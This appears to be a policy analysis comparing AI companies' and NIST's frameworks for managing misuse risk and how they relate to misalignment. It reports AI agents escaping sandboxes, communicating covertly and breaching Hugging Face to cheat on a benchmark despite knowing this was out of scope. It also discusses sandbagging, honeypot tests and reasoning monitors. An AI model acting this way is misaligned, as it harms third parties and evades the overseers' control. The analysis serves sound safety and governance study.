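Assessing some threats also requires knowledge that few people have or are free to share. Information about how a model could help someone make a biological weapon may be closely guarded, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute expects that some companies will lack both the experts and access to them. It proposes that government agencies supply threat profiles and companies contribute what they know about their models. Secret material is hard to include in a risk register open to staff across a company. A small group with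 its own procedures could handle it more easily, and could still report a summary to whoever manages the company's risks as a whole.

A third argument is that a narrow document can set firm triggers, such as capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum takes one example from Meta, "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario where that ability could help someone make a biological weapon. The Forum argues that such triggers let companies avoid paying for safeguards too early or adopting them too late. A single threshold that covered biological weapons, biased hiring and bad advice about loans would be difficult to write.

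The institute made little use of this advantage, since its draft sets no fixed thresholds. In a comment on the first draft, also titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, had urged the institute to recommend capability thresholds. They argued that risk estimates are too unreliable to determine whether a company should release a model. Because testers can assess capabilities more reliably, they thought companies should use risk estimates mainly to set the capability thresholds. The second draft still leaves each organisation to apply its own risk tolerance. A misuse framework can therefore be as vague as a general one about whether a company should release a model.

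### The Forum's case for a short list of extreme risks

The Frontier Model Forum defends frameworks that are narrow in a different way. It argues that special treatment is most valuable for risks with four features. First, the model adds substantially to what existing tools can do. Second, the harm would be very large, on the scale of many people severely hurt or tens of billions of dollars lost. Third, there is a credible path to that harm, even if it is unlikely. Fourth, the harm could happen suddenly or be irreversible, so a company could not wait for the first cases before responding.

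The phishing example fails this test. Even without safeguards, the hypothetical model adds $18.8 million a year in losses, roughly a thousandth of what the Forum has in mind, and a company could learn from early cases. But the Forum includes systems that act against their developers' intentions, so it limits its scope by severity rather than by misuse. A company that followed it would cover bioweapons and rogue models under one policy and most fraud under another.

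The Forum presents these frameworks as an addition to the broader risk policies many developers already have. It also argues that governments largely agree about extreme risks, whereas views on other harms vary between cultures. That agreement may make it easier to write shared rules for extreme risks, but it does not help in deciding how to manage more common kinds of misuse.

### What critics said about the drafts

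The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body, told the institute that the institute's first draft expected more than the science of measurement could deliver. SIIA wanted the institute to give technical guidance where it could and label the other practices "aspirational". It also objected that the draft treated all the models in question alike, although they differ in, for example, how openly their developers release them. Finally, it said the draft left too much of the work to those developers.

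The second draft addresses much of this. It lists seven difficulties in managing misuse, including the doubtful link between test results and real harm, and acknowledges that some practices may only bring a developer closer to an objective that nobody can yet fully achieve. The institute added advice for cloud providers, app stores and other companies, and adapted the guidelines for models whose weights anyone can download. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the wider guidance, and the AI Alliance reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

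Schuett and colleagues had raised a related concern about proportionality. They estimated that at least 180 publicly released models met the clearest criteria in the institute's definition, those for size and training method. About 120 remained after they excluded models with narrow uses, such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought few if any posed serious risks at the time, and wanted the heaviest duties to fall on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. One such duty would be to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The second draft allows practices to vary with a developer's size and resources, but it keeps the definition and adds no computing threshold.

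Other critics thought the institute had paid too little attention to context. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked the institute to distinguish fairly predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from those that depend on the setting, such as those of chatbots. The Center, part of the think tank ITIF, also worried that misuse could spread through networks of AI systems, and wanted a way to report misuse after release. The first draft already recommended reporting to incident databases, but Schuett and colleagues wanted the reports to include near misses, in which a system could have caused harm but did not. In the second draft, the institute lets each developer define which events it will report, so two companies could follow the guidelines and still publish figures that cannot be compared.

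A more basic objection is that a framework limited to misuse neglects accidents. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) praised the chemical and biological appendix but asked the institute to give accidents more prominence. For example, a model might tell a well-meaning researcher how to make a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. The Center expected such cases to make up a significant share of the harm because most users have good intentions. The main guidelines exclude these cases, and the appendix gives them one optional sentence.

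The Center also feared that the guidelines could cause accidents. If a red team obtains what appear to be instructions for making a pathogen, the developer may feel pressure to test them in a laboratory. The institute recommends safe substitutes, but the Center wanted it to discourage the real experiments much more firmly. It also asked for evidence on which safeguards work, and suggested an uplift study in which groups use the same model with different levels of protection. It wanted the guidelines to cover specialised biological models, which it considers the greatest source of risk from newly designed pathogens. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) also commented on the second draft.

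NIST's later publications differ on whether to separate misuse from other incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA (2026) published in October, concerns AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. Its definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed. About two weeks later, NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report that considers misuse together with malfunctions and unintended actions.

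The misuse guidelines also rely partly on NIST's broader guidance. The U.S. AI Safety Institute takes its definition of risk from NIST's general framework and suggests that organisations use the guidelines' seven objectives together with that framework and the Generative AI Profile. It refers developers to the general framework when they plan how to manage misuse, and to both documents for risks the guidelines don't cover, including accidents.

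## The case for a shared process with separate parts for misuse

NIST's misuse guidelines already leave accidents and much of the planning to the agency's general framework. Supporters of a layered framework would make this division deliberate. Biologists might test whether a model helps people make weapons, while another team might test whether it would sabotage its developer's work. Both teams would use the same terms and report to the same executives.

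CDT has supported both a shared process and a separate document for misuse. In 2024 it told NIST that companies should not set up a separate framework for generative AI. In March 2025, commenting on the second draft of the misuse guidelines, it accepted a document about misuse alone because it thought covering every type of risk in one document would be impractical. The two positions are consistent if the misuse document builds on a general process. CDT urged developers to keep using NIST's general guidance for risks that the misuse guidelines leave out, such as discrimination and accidents.

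CDT also observed that many of the practices in the misuse guidelines help with other risks, naming four: anticipating a model's risks and impacts, planning how to manage them, testing thoroughly before release and monitoring for harm afterwards. CDT is clearly right at this general level, but the overlap shrinks once a company starts the work. To test a bank's chatbot for discrimination, staff might compare the answers it gives to customers who differ only in ethnicity. To test it for misuse, a red team would try to make it reveal other people's account details. The two tests can share a deadline, a reporting format and a manager with the power to delay the release, but they would have hardly any questions in common.

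CDT's further requests belong in different layers. It wanted developers to consult independent experts, including social scientists who know how cybercriminals behave or how intimate images spread. A company would need different experts for each threat. CDT also objected to developers reading users' conversations indiscriminately when monitoring for misuse, and recommended techniques that give staff only anonymous, aggregated information. This privacy rule probably works better in the shared layer, because otherwise each team could set up its own monitoring and decide how much to read.

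### What general standards and company frameworks can offer each other

The Oxford memo *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, by Ziosi and 22 co-authors, makes a fuller argument. It compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, and recommends combining the strengths of both.

The standards are strong on method. Under them, a company should define risk, justify its criteria, look for risks systematically and check whether its existing controls work. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 also distinguish top management, which is accountable for managing risk, from the bodies that oversee how it does so. But the standards are abstract, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

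The company frameworks were more concrete. They set capability thresholds and listed safeguards such as misuse filters and staged releases. Anthropic and Microsoft also ran a quick first assessment to decide whether a model needed a deeper one, a step that general standards rarely include. Some companies had channels for reporting serious incidents and invited outside testers. But most frameworks did not explain what they meant by risk, why they had chosen a threshold, or how a test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm.

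In a layered framework, the shared part would require that reasoning for every risk, and the specialised parts would supply the biology or hacking tests. Shared terms alone would remove some confusion. In the standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing a risk with the company's criteria to decide whether it is acceptable. AI companies usually use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, which would be part of risk analysis under the standards. An executive who hears that the evaluation is complete might think someone has judged the risk acceptable, when staff have only run the tests.

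The memo supports layering only indirectly, because the company frameworks it examines deal with severe risks in general, not just misuse. It is also based on published documents, and it acknowledges that companies may do some of the missing reasoning internally.

### How five companies divide the work

All five companies have since published new or updated frameworks. Meta widened its scope the most. Its February 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The second version, published in April 2026 and announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), added a section on loss of control.

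Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses one scale (moderate or lower, high, critical) for all three areas and makes the same two executives responsible for release decisions. It includes an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and out of reach for people who have today's other tools but no general-purpose AI. The last criterion prevents risk creep because Meta no longer counts other companies' models among those tools.

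Meta's tests share a common scale but otherwise differ a great deal. For hacking, the first test is a set of simple puzzles, such as breaking into a single weakly defended machine. If the model's chance of solving them within ten tries is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the cyber risk as moderate or lower. This cut-off is more cautious than it sounds, because a model that succeeds in only 13% of independent attempts has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). Meta treats a model that reaches the cut-off as high-risk until it has tested the model on more realistic targets.

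For chemical and biological weapons, Meta may compare the model with experts, and it tests how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests. For loss of control, it asks whether staff could still assess a model before release and monitor it in operation, rather than trying to list the catastrophes that could follow. It takes this approach because its researchers found that many routes to loss of control involve a failure of one of these checks. This let Meta add a very different risk to its framework without changing how it tests for misuse.

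OpenAI (2026) instead wrote a second document, announced on 28 May 2026, that explains how its practices meet Californian and European law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies one process to cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but gives each risk except manipulation its own three-tier table. In the cyber table, a Tier 2 model removes the obstacles that stop small organisations from expanding their attacks. In the table for loss of control, a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI's approach to manipulation is still exploratory. The company suggests that monitoring after release may suit influence operations better than testing beforehand, so the timing of the work also varies between risks.

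Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines misuse and misalignment more closely. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current in early December. A single table has rows for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses each threat and then the overall risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a chapter on misalignment and explains a revised threshold for novel weapons.

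The row for automated research is an example of layering within a single threshold. Anthropic thinks that once models can do the work of a top research team, a developer should make three separate arguments. The first is that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, has become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The second is the same claim about malicious employees, and the third is that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. One ability therefore requires separate arguments about misuse and misalignment, though the same safeguard can support both. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or models.

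The rules for extra reports also depend on the risk. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model to the public, it must publish a new analysis of the risks, including those from weapons. If it only uses the model internally, it must publish the analysis when the model greatly increases the risk from misalignment or automated research. This makes sense to the extent that the public cannot misuse a model it has no access to, but an employee could still misuse it.

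Google DeepMind has changed its categories several times. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists four areas of ability from the 2024 original: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* reports that by February 2025 the company distinguished misuse from deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals, and had different measures for each. The third version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, begins with common rules for assessing and accepting risk, followed by a section on misuse.

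The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, dated 17 April. A review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the company merged its misalignment and machine learning research categories and added a section on governance, which the reviewer found thin. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post updated in April 2026, says it introduced a new kind of threshold only in certain domains.

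Microsoft has a general programme for all its AI, with extra steps for a few dangerous abilities. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* aligns the general programme with NIST's four functions. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the extra steps for abilities such as helping someone develop CBRN weapons. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, described its relationship to the general programme as "integrated governance". The company issued a new version in February 2026.

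Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) records nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and presumably few of them concerned weapons. A company like Anthropic, whose main product is frontier AI, has less need for such a broad general programme.

| Company | Shared | Separate | Left to other documents or processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Risk scale, criteria for inclusion, release decision | Scenarios and tests for cyber, chemical and biological, and loss of control | Harms that are gradual or partly reversible |
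| OpenAI | Assessment process, plan for responding to safety incidents | Tiers for cyber, CBRN and loss of control | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks (Preparedness Framework) |
| Anthropic | Table of thresholds, Risk Report, final decision | Arguments required for each threat | Everyday misuse (Usage Policy) and legal duties |
| Google DeepMind | Rules for assessing and accepting risk | Misuse section (version 3.0), misalignment combined with machine learning research (3.1) | Google's wider AI safety practices |
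| Microsoft | General AI programme | Extra steps for the most dangerous abilities | Policies for particular scenarios |

### Which parts to share

A company that adopts a layered framework must decide for each part of the process, rather than once for the whole, whether to share it across risks or make it specific to misuse. The five companies mostly agree about sharing governance and reporting, but they disagree about thresholds. Meta has a common scale, while OpenAI numbers its tiers the same way for each risk but describes them differently. Anthropic now describes the argument a developer should make about each threat instead of listing the exact controls that future models will need.

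A common scale is useful only if a given level means much the same thing for every risk. The Oxford memo found it unclear whether the tiers in company frameworks represent equivalent combinations of likelihood and severity. Suppose, hypothetically, that a Tier 2 cyber model carried a 1-in-100 chance per year of an attack that killed 50 people, and a Tier 2 biology model carried a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an outbreak that killed 100,000. The expected deaths per year would be 0.5 for the cyber model and 100 for the biology model. An executive who gave both models equal priority because they had the same label would be overlooking a 200-fold difference in expected deaths. No company could rule out such a mismatch without estimating likelihood and severity for each tier.

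OpenAI's tiers also use different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. The lowest cyber tier uses "publicly available resources" as its baseline, with no date. As public hacking tools improve, a model can therefore offer more help without leaving that tier.

A reasonable rule is to share measures that work against both misuse and misalignment, such as protecting a model's weights, and to keep others, such as refusal training, separate. Even a shared measure needs a separate justification for each risk. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. For weapons, the company argued that a jailbreak was more likely than theft by an employee to give many people access to an unguarded model. For automated research, it argued that the main danger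 was sabotage by the model, which does not depend on theft. If either argument had failed, Anthropic would have had to keep the stricter standard for both risks or set a separate standard for each.

A shared process can also spread mistakes. If the common layer defines harm too narrowly, every specialised part will have the same gap. OpenAI's framework concerns severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and the phishing campaigns in the earlier example fall far below that size. But a common layer can include fraud. Meta lists large-scale scams among its catastrophic cyber outcomes if they cause enough casualties or financial losses.

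### Gaps and contradictions between documents

Coverage of a single risk can end up spread over several documents, as it has for cyberattacks. The table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no row for them. Anthropic covers them in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with Californian law and which has its own tiers. It also restricts some kinds of hacking through its Usage Policy. One change to that policy, described in Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, is meant to prevent new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. In a June proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) named offensive cyber operations as one of four catastrophic risks the law should focus on.

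Anthropic considers hacking dangerous enough to warrant a law, but its voluntary policy does not require the Risk Report to cover it. Although the company may still manage the risk well under its other documents, readers of the report may assume that its overall assessment includes this major kind of misuse even when it doesn't.

OpenAI has a similar problem with manipulation. Its new framework covers manipulation, but the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI also warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so staff would need to know which definition applied if an incident was catastrophic under only one. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says its own practices sometimes go beyond the law. That helps when the Preparedness Framework is stricter, but the new legal framework is broader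 on manipulation.

Anthropic gives a good reason for not putting everything into one document, even though doing so would remove these contradictions. It wants its policy to stay focused on the main measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritises, rather than cover every legal duty. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and deals with statutory definitions elsewhere. Anthropic would have to revise a combined document whenever a legislature changed a definition, and readers would struggle to distinguish the company's beliefs from legal requirements.

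A company could keep its documents separate and still make them easier to use together by publishing a short index. For each kind of harm, the index would list the document that governs it, the person who decides, and the definition that takes priority if definitions conflict. This would reveal risks that no document covers, though it would not strengthen any safeguard.

### Why agreement among companies is weak evidence

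All five companies now combine shared rules with separate treatment of particular risks. They did not arrive at this approach independently, so their agreement doesn't establish that experience taught them layering works. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to publish one. OpenAI acknowledges that its new framework draws on METR's proposal and on industry practice. It also designed the framework to meet legal requirements, as Anthropic did with its compliance framework. The companies' agreement shows what they find workable or have to do, which is weak evidence about what prevents misuse.

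The published reports do not fill this gap. GovAI considers Anthropic's Risk Reports valuable for transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Better evidence might come from a company that changed its framework while keeping its models and safeguards much the same, so that researchers could compare misuse before and after. Meta's April 2026 revision does not allow that comparison, because Meta announced it together with a safety report on Muse Spark, a more capable model that it had also trained to handle safety in a new way.

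## Whether misuse needs different methods from accidents and misaligned models

A shared process saves work only where one task provides information about several risks. If an AI model brings down a hospital's network, the harm to patients may be the same whether the cause was a criminal, a careless engineer or misalignment in the model. The developer may therefore be able to assess that harm once, but would have to prevent each cause in a different way.

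### Threat models and tests

NIST's threat profiles describe attackers, but a threat model for misalignment has no such attacker. The developer instead has to ask which systems the model can reach, how long it runs without supervision and what behaviour its training may have rewarded. For accidents, the developer starts with ordinary use and asks what could go wrong, such as the missing maintenance notice in Shah and colleagues' power-grid example. Only the damage is much the same in all three cases, so a developer can reuse its estimates of how bad the harm would be, but not of how likely it is.

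Capability tests carry over much better from misuse to misaligned models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers try to get as much out of a model as the adversary in the threat model could. They use the best software tools available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The results indicate what a criminal could do with the model after defeating its refusals, and what the model could do if it acted badly on its own.

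The right amount of testing effort may still differ. A tester imitating a petty fraudster would use only the resources a fraudster can afford, whereas a developer may run its own models with far more computing power than it sells to any customer. Uplift studies also reveal little about a model working alone.

A misuse team still has to consider misalignment, because a model may sandbag, or do worse on a test than it would in real use. If a model hid its hacking ability, the team would underestimate how much it could be misused. OpenAI's approach is to find a testing method that overcomes this problem or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

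Misuse work has no real equivalent to tests of a model's own tendencies. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) use models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and look for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also examine whether the models can distinguish the simulation from real use, since a model that can might behave well only when tested. This is less of a concern for a red team looking for jailbreaks, because a prompt that produces dangerous instructions reveals a real weakness whether or not the model recognised the test.

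Rare misconduct is also hard to detect. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, argues that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of alignment because a model could take catastrophic actions too rarely for testers to see one. If a model misbehaved in one of every 10,000 tasks, a thousand tests would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), yet the model would misbehave around 100 times in a million tasks.

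### Safeguards and monitoring

Apart from protecting the model's weights, which helps with both risks, OpenAI's framework separates safeguards against malicious users from those against a misaligned model. OpenAI can guard against malicious users by relying on refusals that withstand jailbreaks, by catching abusers before they do too much harm, or by giving access only to people it trusts. To address misalignment, it can show that the model cannot act on its own, reliably follows human values or instructions, would be stopped by overseers, or lacks the permissions to do damage.

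Screening users does not protect against misaligned models, because a trustworthy customer may be using an untrustworthy model. Judging the user's intent has the same limit, since the request may be innocent and the developer needs to know whether the model did only what was asked. Limiting what the model can access or change helps with both misalignment and accidents, because the limits work whether or not a harmful action is a mistake.

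Monitoring for misuse and monitoring for misalignment can use the same logs and alert the same staff, but they look for different things. A misuse monitor may have to connect one customer's conversations over several weeks, while a misalignment monitor compares the model's reasoning and actions with the task it was given. The appropriate response can also differ. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, explains that when the misalignment monitor pauses a task, the user may have to review the action before it continues. This review makes sense when the user is a possible victim, but it doesn't protect against a user who is the attacker.

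| Step | Work that serves both | Extra work for misuse | Extra work for misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Likely targets and damage | Attackers' skills, resources and motives | Systems within the model's reach, behaviour rewarded in training |
| Test | Tests of full ability, with refusals removed | Jailbreak tests, uplift studies | Tests of the model's own tendencies |
| Safeguard | Protection of weights | Refusals, filters, identity checks | Training to stay within a task, limits on permissions |
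| Monitoring | Logs, staff on call, power to stop activity | Patterns across a user's conversations | Reasoning and actions compared with the task |

### One cyber threshold that triggers two sets of safeguards

OpenAI's framework connects misuse and misalignment most directly through its "High" threshold for hacking. A model reaches this threshold if it removes the obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have misuse safeguards before releasing the model to outsiders, and misalignment safeguards before using it on a large scale internally.

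The second requirement exists because a model that can hack and work alone for long periods might get past OpenAI's own controls. One control is the sandbox, an isolated computer environment that restricts what a model can affect. If a model could escape its sandbox or disable its monitors, OpenAI might lose the ability to track every other risk.

The other thresholds do not have this double role. A model at the High level for biology and chemistry needs both security controls and misuse safeguards, while one at the High level for speeding up AI research needs only security controls. According to the 2025 critique, hacking is the only category that appears to trigger misalignment safeguards, and even that is uncertain because the requirement might apply only to models that can also act alone for long periods. Another of its objections is that safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk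 could mean almost anything.

OpenAI had therefore foreseen that hacking ability could be dangerous without a malicious user. But it required the misalignment safeguards only for large-scale internal use, and the danger arose during a test.

### How a test of hacking ability became an attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. In its 21 July disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that, to measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The models ran as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access.

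OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, got past the controls and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test. An internal research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for hacking, also took part. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

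Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI calls their actions misaligned. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. In their recorded reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the activity was out of scope and unethical, but they joined anyway. The investigators were two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They focused on a single week and did not check OpenAI's report. METR says agents at Anthropic had also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

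An ability that OpenAI tracked mainly because of malicious users became a danger through the models' own behavior. That behavior also had human causes. OpenAI had told the models to develop attacks, removed restraints that its customers' models have, and assigned tasks that may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

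Staff also missed warnings. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and its improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. Accident prevention deals with such failures through better checks on tasks and clearer rules for when to halt them.

### Whether misuse filters would have helped

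The technical report offers some support for using the same safeguards against both risks. OpenAI concluded that the filters in its public products would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But OpenAI had turned the filters off because the benchmark requires working attacks, and a filter strict enough to block them would also have blocked the authorised test. A filter designed to stop users from obtaining attack code cannot allow that code inside the sandbox and block it outside.

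Other measures looked more useful. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that normally surround OpenAI's coding product cut attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. The company also estimates that its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI produced both results after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so they probably overstate how well the measures would have handled a problem it hadn't anticipated.

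By 18 August the company had extended this monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. A misuse team concerned only with customers would have little reason to monitor internal tests.

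The strongest evidence for integration is OpenAI's response to the incident. The company found that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and decided to centralise its response so that the relevant specialists would work together. The incident also led it to warn that criminals may deliberately use groups of cooperating agents to attack other organisations. A separate misuse team would need that information quickly, even though no one had misused a model in this case.

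### Why Astra reached the Critical threshold

The next level in OpenAI's framework, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Either ability would be dangerous whether a person or the model decided to attack.

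In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that, based on internal tests and experts' assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. After more testing, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model to do so. In experts' tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

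The framework had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and required OpenAI to halt development until they were specified. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the incident, and later delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its defences. In the August post on pacing, it acknowledged that it needed to go beyond the existing framework.

OpenAI tested the two sets of safeguards separately. For misuse, it gave Astra forbidden hacking requests that came with jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For misalignment, it built "honeypots", tests that tempt a model to break the rules, from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the surrounding security systems in 56% of these tests when run without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

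Neither result implies the other, because a model could refuse every criminal and still cheat on its own tasks, or stay within its instructions and still help any criminal who wrote them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the release describes stronger protection against harmful hacking "whether that’s due to misuse or misalignment", but the company needed different evidence for each.

### What the UK's hacking test adds

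On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which gives results from its hardest test of hacking ability. The test simulates a company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

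Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and estimates that it used $50 of computing. But the institute had disabled the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in 12 tries are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even so, the result is a large advance since April, when a model first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

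This test provides evidence about both kinds of risk, but not equally. The public uses Astra with its safeguards on, so a criminal would have to defeat them before the result applied. The test's conditions are closer to those of an internal test such as ExploitGym, where the developer has switched the safeguards off. However, the institute tested whether the models could attack a network, not whether they would do so unprompted.

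Comparing this test with OpenAI's honeypots shows why a developer needs to test both a model's ability and its conduct. Astra's abilities make it far more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got into the network. But Sol broke the rules in more than half of the honeypots, while Astra broke them in none. A developer that ran only one of these tests would miss the risk revealed by the other. The honeypot result deserves less confidence, because OpenAI tested its own model and a simulation may not bring out what the model would do in real use.

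### What guidance on misuse leaves out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, pointed out this gap two years before the incident. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), MIRI welcomed the first draft of the misuse guidelines but noted that accidents and misalignment would need separate guidance. It also warned that tests of AI systems could create a false sense of security, and wanted developers to record how accurate their predictions of models' abilities had been.

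The omission is more striking because the guidelines addressed misuse of a class of models that the US government had defined partly by the risk of losing control of them. The executive order behind the guidelines, in a definition quoted in MIRI's comment, listed three examples of dangerous abilities in these models: help with weapons, powerful hacking, and evading human control through deception, which requires no malicious user.

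Supporters of a separate misuse framework can reasonably reply that a shared ability does not imply shared safeguards. Identity checks on customers, for example, would not have helped in the ExploitGym incident, which involved no customers. Supporters can also point out that the incident happened even though OpenAI's framework already covered both risks in one document. OpenAI lacked monitoring and containment strong enough for internal tests, and a separate misalignment framework could have required them.

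This reply is an argument against using one method for everything, but not against testing abilities together. Two teams that tested hacking ability separately might reach different conclusions about the same model. The incident also gives a company a practical reason to have one person decide when a test must stop, since a single run can concern the misuse, misalignment and security teams at once. For hacking, the evidence favours testing capabilities and handling emergencies jointly, but keeping safeguards and the tests of those safeguards separate.

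Integration probably helps most with hacking, because a model can carry out an attack entirely through computers. Making a biological weapon requires laboratory equipment and materials, so a model acting alone faces obstacles that a person with a laboratory does not. The overlap with risks from misaligned models is smaller still for sexual images made without consent, because the danger comes almost entirely from the people who request them. A developer would learn little about that danger by watching what the model does when no one requests such images.

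## Which approach overlooks fewer kinds of misuse

A company can't test for a kind of misuse that nobody there has thought of. Integrated frameworks should overlook fewer kinds of misuse, because their supporters want companies to search widely for harms before deciding which ones to manage. In practice, most companies have written frameworks that cover a few extreme dangers, and they leave much of the misuse they detect to other policies.

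### What twelve company frameworks leave out

The most systematic evidence is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria derived from the integrated process of Campos and colleagues. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and gave more credit for a firm promise than for a statement that the company "may consider" something.

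Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had written down for each criterion, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their peers.

| Part of the process | Median | Highest score | Every peer's best practice combined |
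|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

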